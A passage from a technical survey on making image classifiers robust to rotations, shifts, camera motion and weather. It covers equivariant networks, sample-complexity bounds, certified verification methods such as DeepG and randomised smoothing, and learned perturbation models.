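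t × exp(−t²/4s²)

For s = 2, the estimated shift is 0.94 pixels when the true shift is 1, 1.7 when it is 3, and only 0.6 when it is 6. Blurring both pictures until the spot has width 8 raises the last estimate to 5.2, close enough for a second round with less blur to correct.

The best amount of blur depends on the noise. Vural and Frossard (2014), in *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance*, prove an upper bound on the error of the estimated parameters. The bound grows in proportion to the curvature of the set and to the noise in the image, and also increases with distance from the point where the tangent space touches the set. Blur flattens the set but magnifies the effect of the noise, so the error falls at first as the blur widens and then rises roughly in proportion to the blur's width. By their analysis, the right factor for reducing the blur in each round depends on the noise,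 the curvature and the size of the initial misalignment, although halving it is common practice. Classification errors follow the same pattern as alignment errors.

### Architectures with a built-in symmetry

A network layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

An ordinary convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when the picture shifts, the map of responses shifts with it. To handle 90-degree turns in a similar way, a layer can apply each filter in four orientations, which gives four maps. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four maps change places. An average over all positions and orientations stays the same, so a classifier that uses only such averages gives the same output for all four orientations of the picture. This requires no training and holds even for images unlike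 any in the training data.

The guarantee requires the transformations to form a group, which means that applying any two in succession gives another transformation in the set, and that each has an inverse in the set. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are not a group, since two rotations of 20 degrees make 40. Cropping has no inverse because it discards content outside the frame, and the same is true of brightening that clips pixel values. Even the full set of rotations is a group only for idealized images, because on a square pixel grid, rotations other than multiples of 90 degrees require blending neighboring pixels, which loses detail.

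The symmetric network in the table is exactly symmetric for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but the test contains none of these. It scored 16.9 per cent on the grid, not far above the ordinary network. Random rotations in training raised this to 71.6 per cent, well above an ordinary network trained with random copies but slightly below one also trained with the penalty. It kept about four points more accuracy on unchanged images than the penalised network, though it also had more layers. On SVHN, the best of three specialised architectures reached 84.9 per cent with random rotations, while ordinary networks trained with random copies and a penalty reached about 91 per cent.

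Another design uses a separate network to estimate the turn and shift, then undoes them before classification. When Yang and colleagues did this to the varied CIFAR-10 image, grid accuracy was about 45 per cent. It was 83 per cent when they subtracted the estimate from the true parameters and applied only the remainder to the original photograph, which a deployed classifier does not have. The gap arises because G has no true inverse, so undoing the turn and shift blends and crops the image a second time.

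#### Large models

It is still unclear whether built-in symmetry is worth the trouble when data and computation are plentiful. In the most careful comparison, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide, rather than to process images. This problem has exact symmetry under rotations, shifts and reflections in space. One transformer had this symmetry built in and the other didn't.

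Augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the symmetric one when there were few training examples and thousands of passes through them. It made no difference when there was so much data that each example appeared only once. The symmetric transformer still had about half the loss at every amount of computation tested. According to the fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the computation to match that loss.

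That advantage could largely disappear in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised arithmetic operations, but training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because their symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth as many as the largest language models of the time.

Developers of large scientific models have moved towards augmentation. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2, and several later models did the same. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), augmentation performs similarly in these cases, with simpler code and less computation. The paper adds that these models are all transformers and that their tasks involve only a few kinds of symmetry, including angle-preserving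 ones that transformers learn efficiently. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) argues for built-in symmetry when test orientations are missing from the training data, though its networks have only about 3,500 and 20,000 parameters. None of this work measures worst-case accuracy on photographs, so the small networks of 2019 remain more relevant evidence for image classifiers.

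### Why a few parameters need little extra data

When m is small, learning a classifier that is right on whole reachable sets need not take many more training images than usual.

The covering argument for Lipschitz maps gives the number of settings that a grid needs. If Δ is a cube with sides of length 1 and L is the Lipschitz constant of G, every image in B(x) is within r of some grid image when the number of settings is about

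K = (L√m / 2r)^m

or (1/r)^m if we ignore the constants. K is exponential in m, but its logarithm is m × log(L√m / 2r). Any cost that depends only on log K therefore grows almost linearly in m.

The amount of training data is such a cost. The VC dimension v of a family of classifiers with two labels is the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way, and the number of training images needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to it. Now count a classifier as right about an image only if it is right at all K settings. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves that this stricter standard multiplies the VC dimension by at most about log K. The argument is short. From n images we get nK varied images, and a standard lemma (Sauer–Shelah) says that the family can label these in at most (enK/v)^v ways. The labels determine which of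 the n images count as right. To produce all 2^n patterns of right and wrong, the family therefore needs

n ≤ v × log₂(enK/v)

For the 775 settings of the usual grid, this limits n to about 15v. For the 254 million settings that bring every reachable image within 4/255 of a grid image, the limit is about 34v. Making the grid 330,000 times larger little more than doubles the bound. The same calculation for the L∞ ball, with its 2^3072 smaller balls, gives about 3,085v. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that robustness in the ball requires that much more data.

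A classifier could still fail between the grid settings unless its score at each grid image exceeds zero by more than the score can change over a distance r. Otherwise, the guarantee has to allow some slack. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) allows slack by testing the learner on a somewhat smaller set of changes than the one used to define the best achievable error, and it uses covering numbers to count the changes that matter.

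#### When the bound is much worse

Not every theorem about finitely many changes depends on their number in this way. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treat training as a game between a learner and an adversary with K possible changes per image. The adversary repeatedly shifts weight towards the changes that fooled earlier classifiers, the learner trains a new classifier on the reweighted images, and the final answer comes from one of these classifiers chosen at random. For an error within ε of the best possible, except with probability η, they show that a number of images on the order of

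( v K log K + log(1/η) ) / ε²

is enough. K now appears outside the logarithm, so with K = (1/r)^m the bound is exponential in m. The extra factor comes with the mixtures of classifiers that their method produces. It doesn't mean that learning is this hard, since the simpler argument above applies to any single classifier from the family.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) shows that every family with finite VC dimension v is still robustly learnable when the set of changes is arbitrary and possibly infinite, but the general bound on the training data needed grows like 2^v. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts an example with v = 1 in which every method that must choose a classifier from the family fails. Ordinary network training is such a method. The example can't arise when the number of changes is bounded,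 so a Lipschitz map with few parameters avoids this failure, up to the tolerance r.

### How invariance saves data

So far robustness has been an extra requirement that increases the amount of data needed. But knowing that the label doesn't change also gives a learner information, which can reduce the number of images it needs.

In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) work out how much training data invariance saves. They mainly consider groups of transformations, where all the transformed versions of an image form its orbit. For example, rotating 100 upright images by each multiple of 30 degrees gives 1,200 pictures, twelve in each orbit. A flexible network that can label these pictures in every possible way has a VC dimension of 1,200 on them. If all the pictures in an orbit must share a label, only 100 labels can be chosen freely.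 A learner that ignores the symmetry may need training data in proportion to 1,200, whereas with data augmentation an amount in proportion to 100 is enough.

Augmentation isn't always the best use of the symmetry, because it enforces a constant label only on the orbits of training images. Shao and colleagues give a method that labels each test image by considering only classifiers that are constant on that image's orbit as well. In extreme cases this leaves nothing to learn, while augmentation still needs many examples. The method shows what is possible in principle, but it isn't practical for photographs because it has to solve a new combinatorial problem for every test image. It also works for sets of transformations that don't form a group, as long as they include leaving the image unchanged.

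Augmentation can also do harm if no classifier in the family is invariant. Suppose land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, and the family contains only two classifiers, both of which use only the background. Ordinary training finds the right one from a single photograph. Augmentation that swaps the backgrounds makes both classifiers equally wrong on the training data, and the number of examples needed for training can then grow with the number of different birds. This comparison counts only errors on unchanged photographs. The classifier that ordinary training finds fails on every photograph with a swapped background, so if the goal is robustness to the background, it is better to reject that classifier and use a richer family.

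Harm of this sort seems to be rare on real data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strong departures from symmetry in every benchmark it examined, such as objects appearing mostly upright, but augmentation clearly lowered test performance only on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes. The paper also notes that models without built-in symmetry can be accurate on the usual test data but fail on transformed versions of it.

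#### The exact gain for kernel regression

For one class of methods the saving is known exactly. Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth function to noisy values and has a closed-form solution. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, assume that the data fill a compact manifold and that the true function is constant on the orbits of a compact group. With n examples, the best achievable error is proportional to

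(σ² V / n)^(s / (s + q/2))

where σ² is the variance of the noise and s measures how smooth the function is. V and q are the volume and dimension of the space in which each orbit counts as a single point.

Building in invariance to a finite group divides V by the number of transformations in the group, so invariance to four rotations has the same effect as four times as many examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that for data on a sphere, the gain reaches this full factor only as n grows. Invariance to a continuous group also lowers the dimension q, by at most the dimension of the group.

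The second gain is modest for images. If CIFAR-10 has 35 dimensions, as estimated, s = 35, and three nuisance parameters form such a group, then reducing the error tenfold would take about 32 times as many examples without invariance and 29 times as many with it. For MNIST, with 14 dimensions and s = 14, the factors would be about 32 and 25. Most of the saving would have to come from the smaller volume V. Neither gain applies directly to rotations of up to 30 degrees, because they don't form a group.

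### What the theorems leave to training

These results describe the best classifier, or every classifier that fits the training data well enough, but they don't show that gradient descent on a neural network finds an invariant one. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own theorem, and their table supports it, since training on random copies left a gap of more than 30 points between accuracy on unchanged images and on the grid. Measurements inside networks also suggest that they learn the symmetry only partially. In *SEIS* (2026), training an 18-layer network on affine-transformed images raised an equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62. Training strengthened the symmetry but didn't guarantee it the way an equivariant architecture does.

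Building in one invariance also doesn't guarantee any other. The theorems take the set of transformations as given, and a classifier that is constant under all of them can still vary freely under anything else. The symmetric network's failures on small rotations are one example, and the networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on images with black corners and tested on images with reflected corners are another.

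## Proving robustness for every parameter value

Neither training nor a search that finds no failures guarantees that a classifier ignores changes of angle or position. However fine the grid, a grid search leaves infinitely many settings untested between neighbouring points, and it doesn't limit how much the classifier's output can change between them. A proof has to establish that limit. It gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas a search gives an upper bound.

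### Margin and slope

Let the margin at δ be the classifier's score for the correct label on G(x, δ) minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier is right wherever the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is M at a grid setting δ₀ and can't change by more than L per unit of the parameter. Then

margin(δ) ≥ M − L |δ − δ₀|

so every setting closer to δ₀ than M/L is safe, including all those that nobody tested. If the safe intervals around the grid settings together cover Δ, the classifier is right on all of B(x).

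For example, suppose rotations range from −30 to 30 degrees, the margin changes by at most 4 per degree, and it is just over 2 at every grid angle. Robustness is then guaranteed within half a degree on either side of each grid angle, so 60 one-degree cells cover the range. If the margin at some angle is only 0.5, the guarantee extends just an eighth of a degree on either side, and the proof needs extra grid points around that angle.

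Three parameters with 60 values each give 60³ = 216,000 cells. This count assumes that the slope bounds the combined effect of changing all three parameters at once. If changing any one parameter alone could use up the whole margin, the margin has to be divided among the three, which takes 180 values per parameter and 5.8 million cells.

Finding L is the hard part. L is at most the rate at which the image moves multiplied by the steepest response of the network. The first factor is easy to compute, and for the picture with a single edge it is 4.9 per pixel of shift. A simple bound on the second comes from multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch distances. For ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, this bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With a margin of 2, covering shifts of up to 3 pixels either way along one axis would then take about 434,000 cells. The network's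 actual slope may be thousands of times smaller, but a proof can rely only on a guaranteed bound. Researchers therefore look for practical certificates that need fewer cells.

### Enumerating every distinct picture

If a program rotates an image by copying the nearest pixel, without blending, the picture stays the same until the angle changes enough to change some pixel's source. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool based on this fact. For a rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel along a circle around the image centre and records the angles at which the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. The picture doesn't change between consecutive recorded angles, so running the classifier once per interval covers every angle without using the slope of the classifier's output.

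VeriVis needs an image, a type of change, a range for that change and query access to the classifier, but not the network's weights. Pei and colleagues applied it to ten networks and five commercial vision services. Its guarantee is exact for the given image.

The number of images to check depends on the type of change. Adding a whole number to every pixel value gives 511 settings, from −255 to 255, whatever the size of the image. For an image of n pixels, the number grows in proportion to n for shifts, n² for rotations and n³ for shear along both axes. An image of 299 by 299 pixels needs at most 95,496 angles to cover rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. Checking them all at a thousand images a second would take about a minute and a half.

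On average, VeriVis verified 31.7 per cent of the test images, and it found failures in every system. The test compares the system's label for the varied picture with its predictions for the original, not with the true label. A verified image can therefore have the wrong label at every parameter value, so this figure isn't a certified accuracy.

The method has no interpolation error because it does not interpolate. Bilinear blending with 256 brightness levels would still produce a finite number of distinct pictures, but far more of them, because each of the photograph's 268,203 values would pass through the levels between its neighbours at its own set of angles.

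### Why one box or one ball encloses too much

With blending, the proof has to cover a continuous set of pictures, B(x). Most network verifiers need the set to be described by simple inequalities, so the usual approach is to enclose B(x) in a larger set that can be described this way and prove that the classifier is right everywhere inside it.

The simplest enclosure is a pixel box, which records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as δ varies. When the single edge moves by up to one pixel, the 96 values in one column change together along a straight line. The box lets all 96 vary independently, so it also contains pictures in which that column is random speckle.

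Every pixel value in a detailed photograph may change, and a proof for the box has to allow for the worst combination of changes. As in the L∞ ball, that combination can alter the classifier's output about 55 times as much as a typical change of the same size.

An L2 ball large enough to contain the single-edge picture turned by 30 degrees fails for the same reason as the enlarged L∞ ball. Turning the picture, with the corners filled in black, moves it about 16 units, while a uniform grey picture is only 13.9 units from the original. Balls of that size around two pictures with different labels can therefore both contain the grey picture.

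Measurements confirm the problem with boxes. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that interval boxes certified 20.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees and none for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Boxes can work if each one covers a very small part of the range. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier for graphics processors that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. This made it fast enough to use during training, so they could train networks to be easy to certify. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) later tested this verifier, FGV, in *Certified geometric robustness*. One network trained this way reached a certified share of 63.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using 100,000 boxes, each 0.0002 degrees wide. On a network without this training, the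 certified share levelled off at 23 per cent. Making the boxes another ten times narrower raised the time from 44 to 443 seconds without increasing that share.

### Linear bounds on each pixel

A tighter enclosure lets the bounds depend on the parameter. For each pixel value p(θ), one looks for two lines that satisfy

A₁θ + B₁ ≤ p(θ) ≤ A₂θ + B₂

at every angle in an interval. A pixel box is the special case in which both lines are flat. For the edge that moves by up to one pixel, bilinear blending makes each value an exact linear function of the shift, so the two lines coincide and the enclosure contains no extra pictures at all.

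Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced this method in a system called DeepG. For the lower line it works as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles and find the line that stays below all the samples and is closest to them on average.
2. Bound the slope of the gap between the pixel's curve and this line.
3. Divide the interval into small pieces, compute the gap at the middle of each, and subtract the slope times half the width of the piece. If the lowest result is negative, move the line down by that amount.

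The third step applies the margin-and-slope argument to a pixel instead of a classifier. Suppose the gap between the line and the curve changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and a one-degree interval is divided into 250 equal pieces. If the line is on or below the curve at the middle of every piece, lowering it by 0.001 ensures that it is on or below the curve throughout the interval. The lowered line accounts for interpolation error because p(θ) is the pixel value after blending and the slope bound includes the effect of the blending formula.

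A network verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If a unit replaces negative numbers with zero and its input could be either positive or negative, the verifier bounds the unit's output between two lines, which loosens the result a little. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

The proof therefore requires the image, the formula for G, the parameter range and all the network's weights. A successful proof guarantees the result for every parameter value in the range. If the attempt fails, it is inconclusive, because the image that makes it fail may lie in the enclosure but outside B(x). Splitting the range into smaller intervals helps because the lines fit more closely in each one. An attacker can also use these enclosures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses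 DeepG's bounds to help prove that the classifier is wrong throughout a region of parameters.

### Smoothing the classifier

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that its slope is known in advance. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input image, varies each by a random parameter value, runs the original network on all of them and outputs the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues added a similar vote at test time, but randomised smoothing allows a proof of robustness when the random values come from a suitable distribution.

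For shifts, let the random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the network gives the correct label to a randomly shifted copy. If an attacker first moves the picture by α, the random shifts are centred on α instead of zero. In the worst case, the network is right on one side of a straight line in the parameter space and wrong on the other, and the attacker moves directly towards the wrong side. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |α|/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. It stays above one half if

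|α| < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is again M/L, with margin M = Φ⁻¹(p) and slope L = 1/σ, and it holds for any network. Li and colleagues use a slightly sharper version that also includes the probability of the second most likely label.

The formula explains why they certified no ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels with σ = 20, though they certified 50.0 per cent with σ = 30 and 55.4 per cent with σ = 40. They estimated p from 100,000 random copies and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Even if every copy gets the right label, that shows only that p is above 0.99993, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81. The guarantee then extends to at most 76 pixels with σ = 20 and 114 with σ = 30.

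The argument requires two successive changes to equal a single change of the same kind. This is true of Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast changes without clipping, and whole-pixel shifts with reflected borders, none of which have interpolation error.

#### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees doesn't give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30, because each rotation blends neighboring pixels. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore add noise to the pixels rather than to the parameters. They rotate the image by a sample of angles and use pixel noise to find an L2 ball around each rotated picture in which the smoothed label can't change. If these balls cover B(x), the smoothed label can't change anywhere in the set.

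The proof therefore covers B(x) with small balls, as in the definition of the covering number. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5 and p = 0.99, each ball has radius 1.16, which is enough for a shift of about a quarter of a pixel in the single-edge picture. The proof can succeed with a few hundred of these balls when it would fail with one large ball, because the small balls all stay close to B(x).

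The interpolation error is the distance from a picture in B(x) to the nearest sampled picture. To bound it, Li and colleagues add a finer set of angles between the sampled ones and compute distances between pictures there, without running the classifier. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much these distances can change between the fine angles. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, this took less than two seconds per image. They also paint everything outside the largest centred circle black, so that content entering at the corners causes no sudden jumps.

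The guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so relying on it requires running the network on many noisy copies of each image.

### Certified accuracies and computing times

Super-DeepG, the method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, computes the same kind of linear bounds as DeepG, but much faster. The best line must touch at least one of the samples, since otherwise raising it would give a closer fit. Super-DeepG therefore tries a line through each sample and keeps the best, doing this for all pixels at once. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step splitting with a fixed set of pieces.

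The table gives the share of test images that each method certified for every rotation in the range.

| Dataset and rotation | Method | Certified (%) | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 98 | 211 s |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 98 | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | 65 | 2,390 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | 65 | 1.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV, with its own training | 63.2 | 1.0 s |
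| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Smoothing | 70.6 | usually under 200 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | Smoothing | 63.6 | usually under 200 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, ±5° | Super-DeepG | 18 | 3.7 s |
| ImageNet, ±30° | Smoothing | 30.4 | about 200 to 2,000 s |

Small differences between methods mean little because the networks differ and the DeepG and Super-DeepG figures come from only 100 images each. DeepG ran on a CPU and the others on GPUs, so the speed-up of several hundred times is partly due to hardware.

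On MNIST, the certified share equals the network's accuracy on unchanged digits, which is the highest it could be for these rotations. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 63.6 per cent of images, while DeepG certified 10.6 per cent. They gave DeepG at most 1,000 seconds per image, which may explain part of the gap. The best attack they tried left 69.2 per cent correctly classified, so the smoothed classifier's worst-case accuracy on those images is probably between 63.6 and 69.2 per cent.

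On ImageNet, certification comes with a large loss of accuracy on unchanged images. The smoothed classifier for rotations gets 46.2 per cent of them right, while the ordinary network gets 74.4. Under the rotation attacks tried, the two scored almost the same, with 37.8 per cent for the smoothed classifier and 37.0 for the ordinary network. Under attacks that scaled images by up to 30 per cent, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8 per cent against 36.4. Nobody has proved that the ordinary network is robust, but the attacks had only one parameter to search, so they are unlikely to have missed most of its failures. Someone who wants robustness to scaling more than a proof of it might reasonably choose the ordinary network.

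*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses a more complicated bound, replacing each line with several connected pieces that follow the pixel's curve more closely. On MNIST with six-degree intervals, this certified 91 per cent of images in 28.3 seconds each, while single lines certified 86 per cent in 1.14 seconds each. With one-degree intervals, however, single lines certified 98 per cent in 0.40 seconds each. When only one parameter varies, narrow intervals with simple bounds have so far been the better choice.

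### Camera motion

For a moving camera, G has to describe how a three-dimensional scene projects onto the image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does this for flat objects such as traffic signs and runway markings. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight and divides by depth to produce perspective. The homography has a closed formula in the camera's three angles and three position coordinates. Durand and colleagues use this formula to bound the slope of each pixel value, then fit piecewise linear bounds as before. If the camera only turns about its own centre, the formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat, because nearby and distant objects don't shift relative to each other.

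The share of test images that can be certified is low. For a sideways turn of the camera (yaw) of up to 5 degrees, it is 25 per cent on MNIST, 7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and zero on a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST, the share falls from 76 per cent for a range of 1 degree to zero for a range of 10. For a classifier that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, the share was 16 per cent when the camera could move by up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent when it could turn by up to 1 degree.

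These figures are weaker evidence that the networks are vulnerable than Durand and colleagues suggest, because the bounds also enclose pictures that no camera position produces. Durand and colleagues bound each range as a whole, with at most two linear pieces per bound, although they name splitting the range as the usual remedy for loose bounds. Super-DeepG's certified share on rotated digits rose from 86 to 98 per cent with narrower intervals, so some of the camera failures may also come from the bounds. On the traffic signs, 178 checks ran out of time. Searching for camera positions that actually make the networks fail would show how much of the weakness is real.

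Other work on camera motion covers very small ranges or gives weaker guarantees. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses indoor scenes reconstructed from dense point clouds, so it isn't limited to flat objects. It encloses the views in pixel boxes, each covering a tiny camera motion, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Covering a full degree would take 2,000 such boxes. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lets all six camera parameters vary at once, within 1 degree and 1 millimetre, for robot-control models. But it samples camera positions at random, so its guarantee is only probabilistic for positions drawn the same way and can't rule out a rare failure.

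### The cost of more parameters

Most of these certificates cover a single parameter. Super-DeepG used 60 intervals for MNIST rotations over a range of 60 degrees. For shifts of up to one pixel along two axes, it used intervals of 0.2 pixels, which gave 100 cells. If the same widths were enough for the running example, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, it would need 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 cells. At the speed Super-DeepG reached on CIFAR-10 rotations, certifying them would take nearly an hour and a half per photograph. The actual time would probably be longer, because bounds get looser when several parameters vary together. A grid test of 775 settings takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

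Smoothing over the parameters avoids this growth because each random draw varies all the parameters at once. Li and colleagues combined five parameters (blur, shifts along two axes, brightness and contrast) and certified 58.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 32.8 per cent of ImageNet images. The ranges were modest. For CIFAR-10, they covered shifts of up to 5 pixels and changes of 10 per cent in brightness and contrast. The method also works only for changes that combine in the required way. If rotation is added, a range of angles must again be covered with samples.

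### The modelled map and the physical camera

Every certificate depends on the exact G in the proof, including the blending and how the corners are filled. Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees with black borders, and 42 per cent with borders that repeat or reflect the picture. The smoothing proof for brightness assumes that pixel values can exceed the maximum, but a real camera clips them.

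The physical change may also involve effects that the formula omits. Durand and colleagues assume a known lens and a flat object that nothing blocks. When a real camera moves past a sign on a post, the background shifts relative to the sign, and other objects may hide part of the sign. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they had to choose a focal length, and a different choice would change the set of pictures that the same 5 degrees produces. A correct proof for their G therefore doesn't establish that the classifier will be right on the photographs the camera takes.

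Each proof also covers only one image. Pei and colleagues call a system locally safe if it passes for one given input, and globally safe if it passes for all inputs. All the certified accuracies above are the share of test images on which the system is locally safe. They can be used to estimate that share for new photographs of the same kind, but each new photograph needs its own proof.

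## Variation with no formula or too many parameters

All the certificates described so far, and most of the searches, rely on a formula for G. No such formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in a snowstorm. However, the min-max problem only requires a way to compute G(x, δ), and a neural network fitted to examples can provide one. This introduces a new source of error, because the network may produce unrealistic images and miss some realistic ones. It is also doubtful that a few parameters can describe snow, since every flake has its own position.

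### Learning the map from unpaired photographs

Robey and colleagues start with two collections of photographs, A without the variation and B with it, such as road signs in sunshine and road signs in snow. The photographs need no labels, and no sign has to appear in both collections. If x is a random picture from A and δ is a random list of m numbers, then G(x, δ) should look like a random picture from B. The task is therefore to find network weights θ that solve

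min over θ of dist( P_B, distribution of G_θ(x, δ) )

where P_B is the distribution of pictures in B and dist measures how far apart two distributions are.

They use MUNIT, an existing method for translating between two collections of images. It works as follows:

1. An encoder splits a picture into a content code, which should describe the sign and the scene, and a short nuisance code, which should describe the weather.
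2. A decoder combines the content code of a picture from A with a random nuisance code to make a new picture.
3. Another network learns to tell these new pictures from real ones in B, and the decoder learns to fool it.

The nuisance code serves as δ. It has two numbers for small pictures, such as photographed house numbers, and eight for road signs and ImageNet photographs. Robey and colleagues wanted a code short enough to search but long enough to capture the variation.

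Matching the two distributions doesn't determine G. If stop signs and speed limit signs were equally common, a map that swapped them while changing sun to snow would match B just as well, but it would make the labels wrong. Only the design of the network, which passes the content code on to the decoder, makes such maps less likely. The distributions are also matched only over the whole collection, so the reachable set of one photograph may not include that sign in every kind of weather in which it could appear.

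Once G is fixed, Robey and colleagues train the classifier on the worst of k random draws of δ (model-based robust training, MRT), on the result of k gradient steps in δ (model-based adversarial training, MAT) or on k randomly varied copies of each image (model-based data augmentation, MDA). All three also include the loss on the unchanged image. In the published pseudocode, MRT keeps the draw with the highest total loss over a whole batch, rather than the worst δ for each image. This makes the search much weaker. If losses are independent and normally distributed, the worst of ten draws for a single image has a loss about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. When one draw is chosen for a batch of 64 images, the average loss per image is only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. This makes MRT close to plain augmentation, which may be why MRT and MDA usually gave similar results.

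MRT, which uses random draws, mostly did better than MAT, which uses gradient steps. When the test images were brighter than the training images, MRT reached 70.9 per cent accuracy on house numbers and MAT reached 52.2. On German road signs, MAT did better, with 64.8 per cent to MRT's 50.4.

### Results on corrupted photographs

The largest test used ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. Robey and colleagues learned each map from ten classes, then trained and tested the classifier on fifty other classes. The table compares MDA, using three random copies of each image, to ordinary training and to AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of standard image changes.

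| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | AugMix | Learned map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

Robey and colleagues describe gains of up to 30 points over baseline methods. In the table, the gains over ordinary training range from 9 points for contrast to 26 for brightness. AugMix did better on fog. AugMix's first three scores are below the 2 per cent expected from guessing among fifty classes, so something probably went wrong in those runs, and they are poor evidence against the method.

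The maps also improved accuracy on conditions and datasets they were not learned from. One experiment used road signs with snow, haze, rain or loss of colour at five levels of severity. The map for snow was learned from only clean pictures and level 2, but the classifier trained with it got 70.7 per cent right at level 5. Ordinary training on labelled pictures from both levels gave 60.9 per cent. A map of background colours learned on MNIST digits raised accuracy on a set of handwritten Japanese characters from 47.9 to 89.1 per cent.

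To test whether a better map gives a more robust classifier, Robey and colleagues saved copies of one map after between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained classifiers with each copy. The map was meant to raise the contrast of house numbers. After 10 steps it produced random noise, and the classifier did about as well as one with ordinary training. Accuracy rose as the map improved. In the main experiment on this task, ordinary training scored 55.9 per cent and MRT with a fully trained map scored 74.3 per cent. This is good evidence for one change on one dataset. Robey and colleagues add that a learned map is not guaranteed to reflect real conditions.

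These are all average accuracies on a fixed set of altered pictures. They show that training on the learned set helps with real or simulated bad weather, but they don't measure the worst case over Δ.

### Learning the map from pairs

One can learn the map more directly from pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the variation. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. Wong and Kolter worked at the same time as Robey and colleagues, and each group describes the variations in the other's work as simple.

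Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder sees both pictures and outputs a normal distribution over a latent code z, a list of numbers that should describe the alteration. The prior network sees only x and outputs another normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x). The decoder g(z, x) tries to rebuild x̃ from the code and the original picture. Training maximises

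E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( encoder's distribution, prior's distribution )

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The KL divergence in the second is large when the encoder has to pass on a lot of information that one couldn't guess from x alone. After training, the learned set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

This is a reachable set whose nuisance space is an L2 ball of radius ε. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing for L2 balls therefore work on it almost unchanged, with the decoder placed in front of the classifier.

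#### Two measures of quality

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have:

- The necessary subset property holds with error η if S(x) contains a picture within η of the real altered picture x̃.
- The sufficient likelihood property holds at level η if x̃ has an average probability density of at least η when one draws u at random from the ball.

A worst-case test can't reveal failures on real alterations that the set leaves out, so the set needs to include them. For augmentation, realistic pictures need to come up often when images are drawn from the set.

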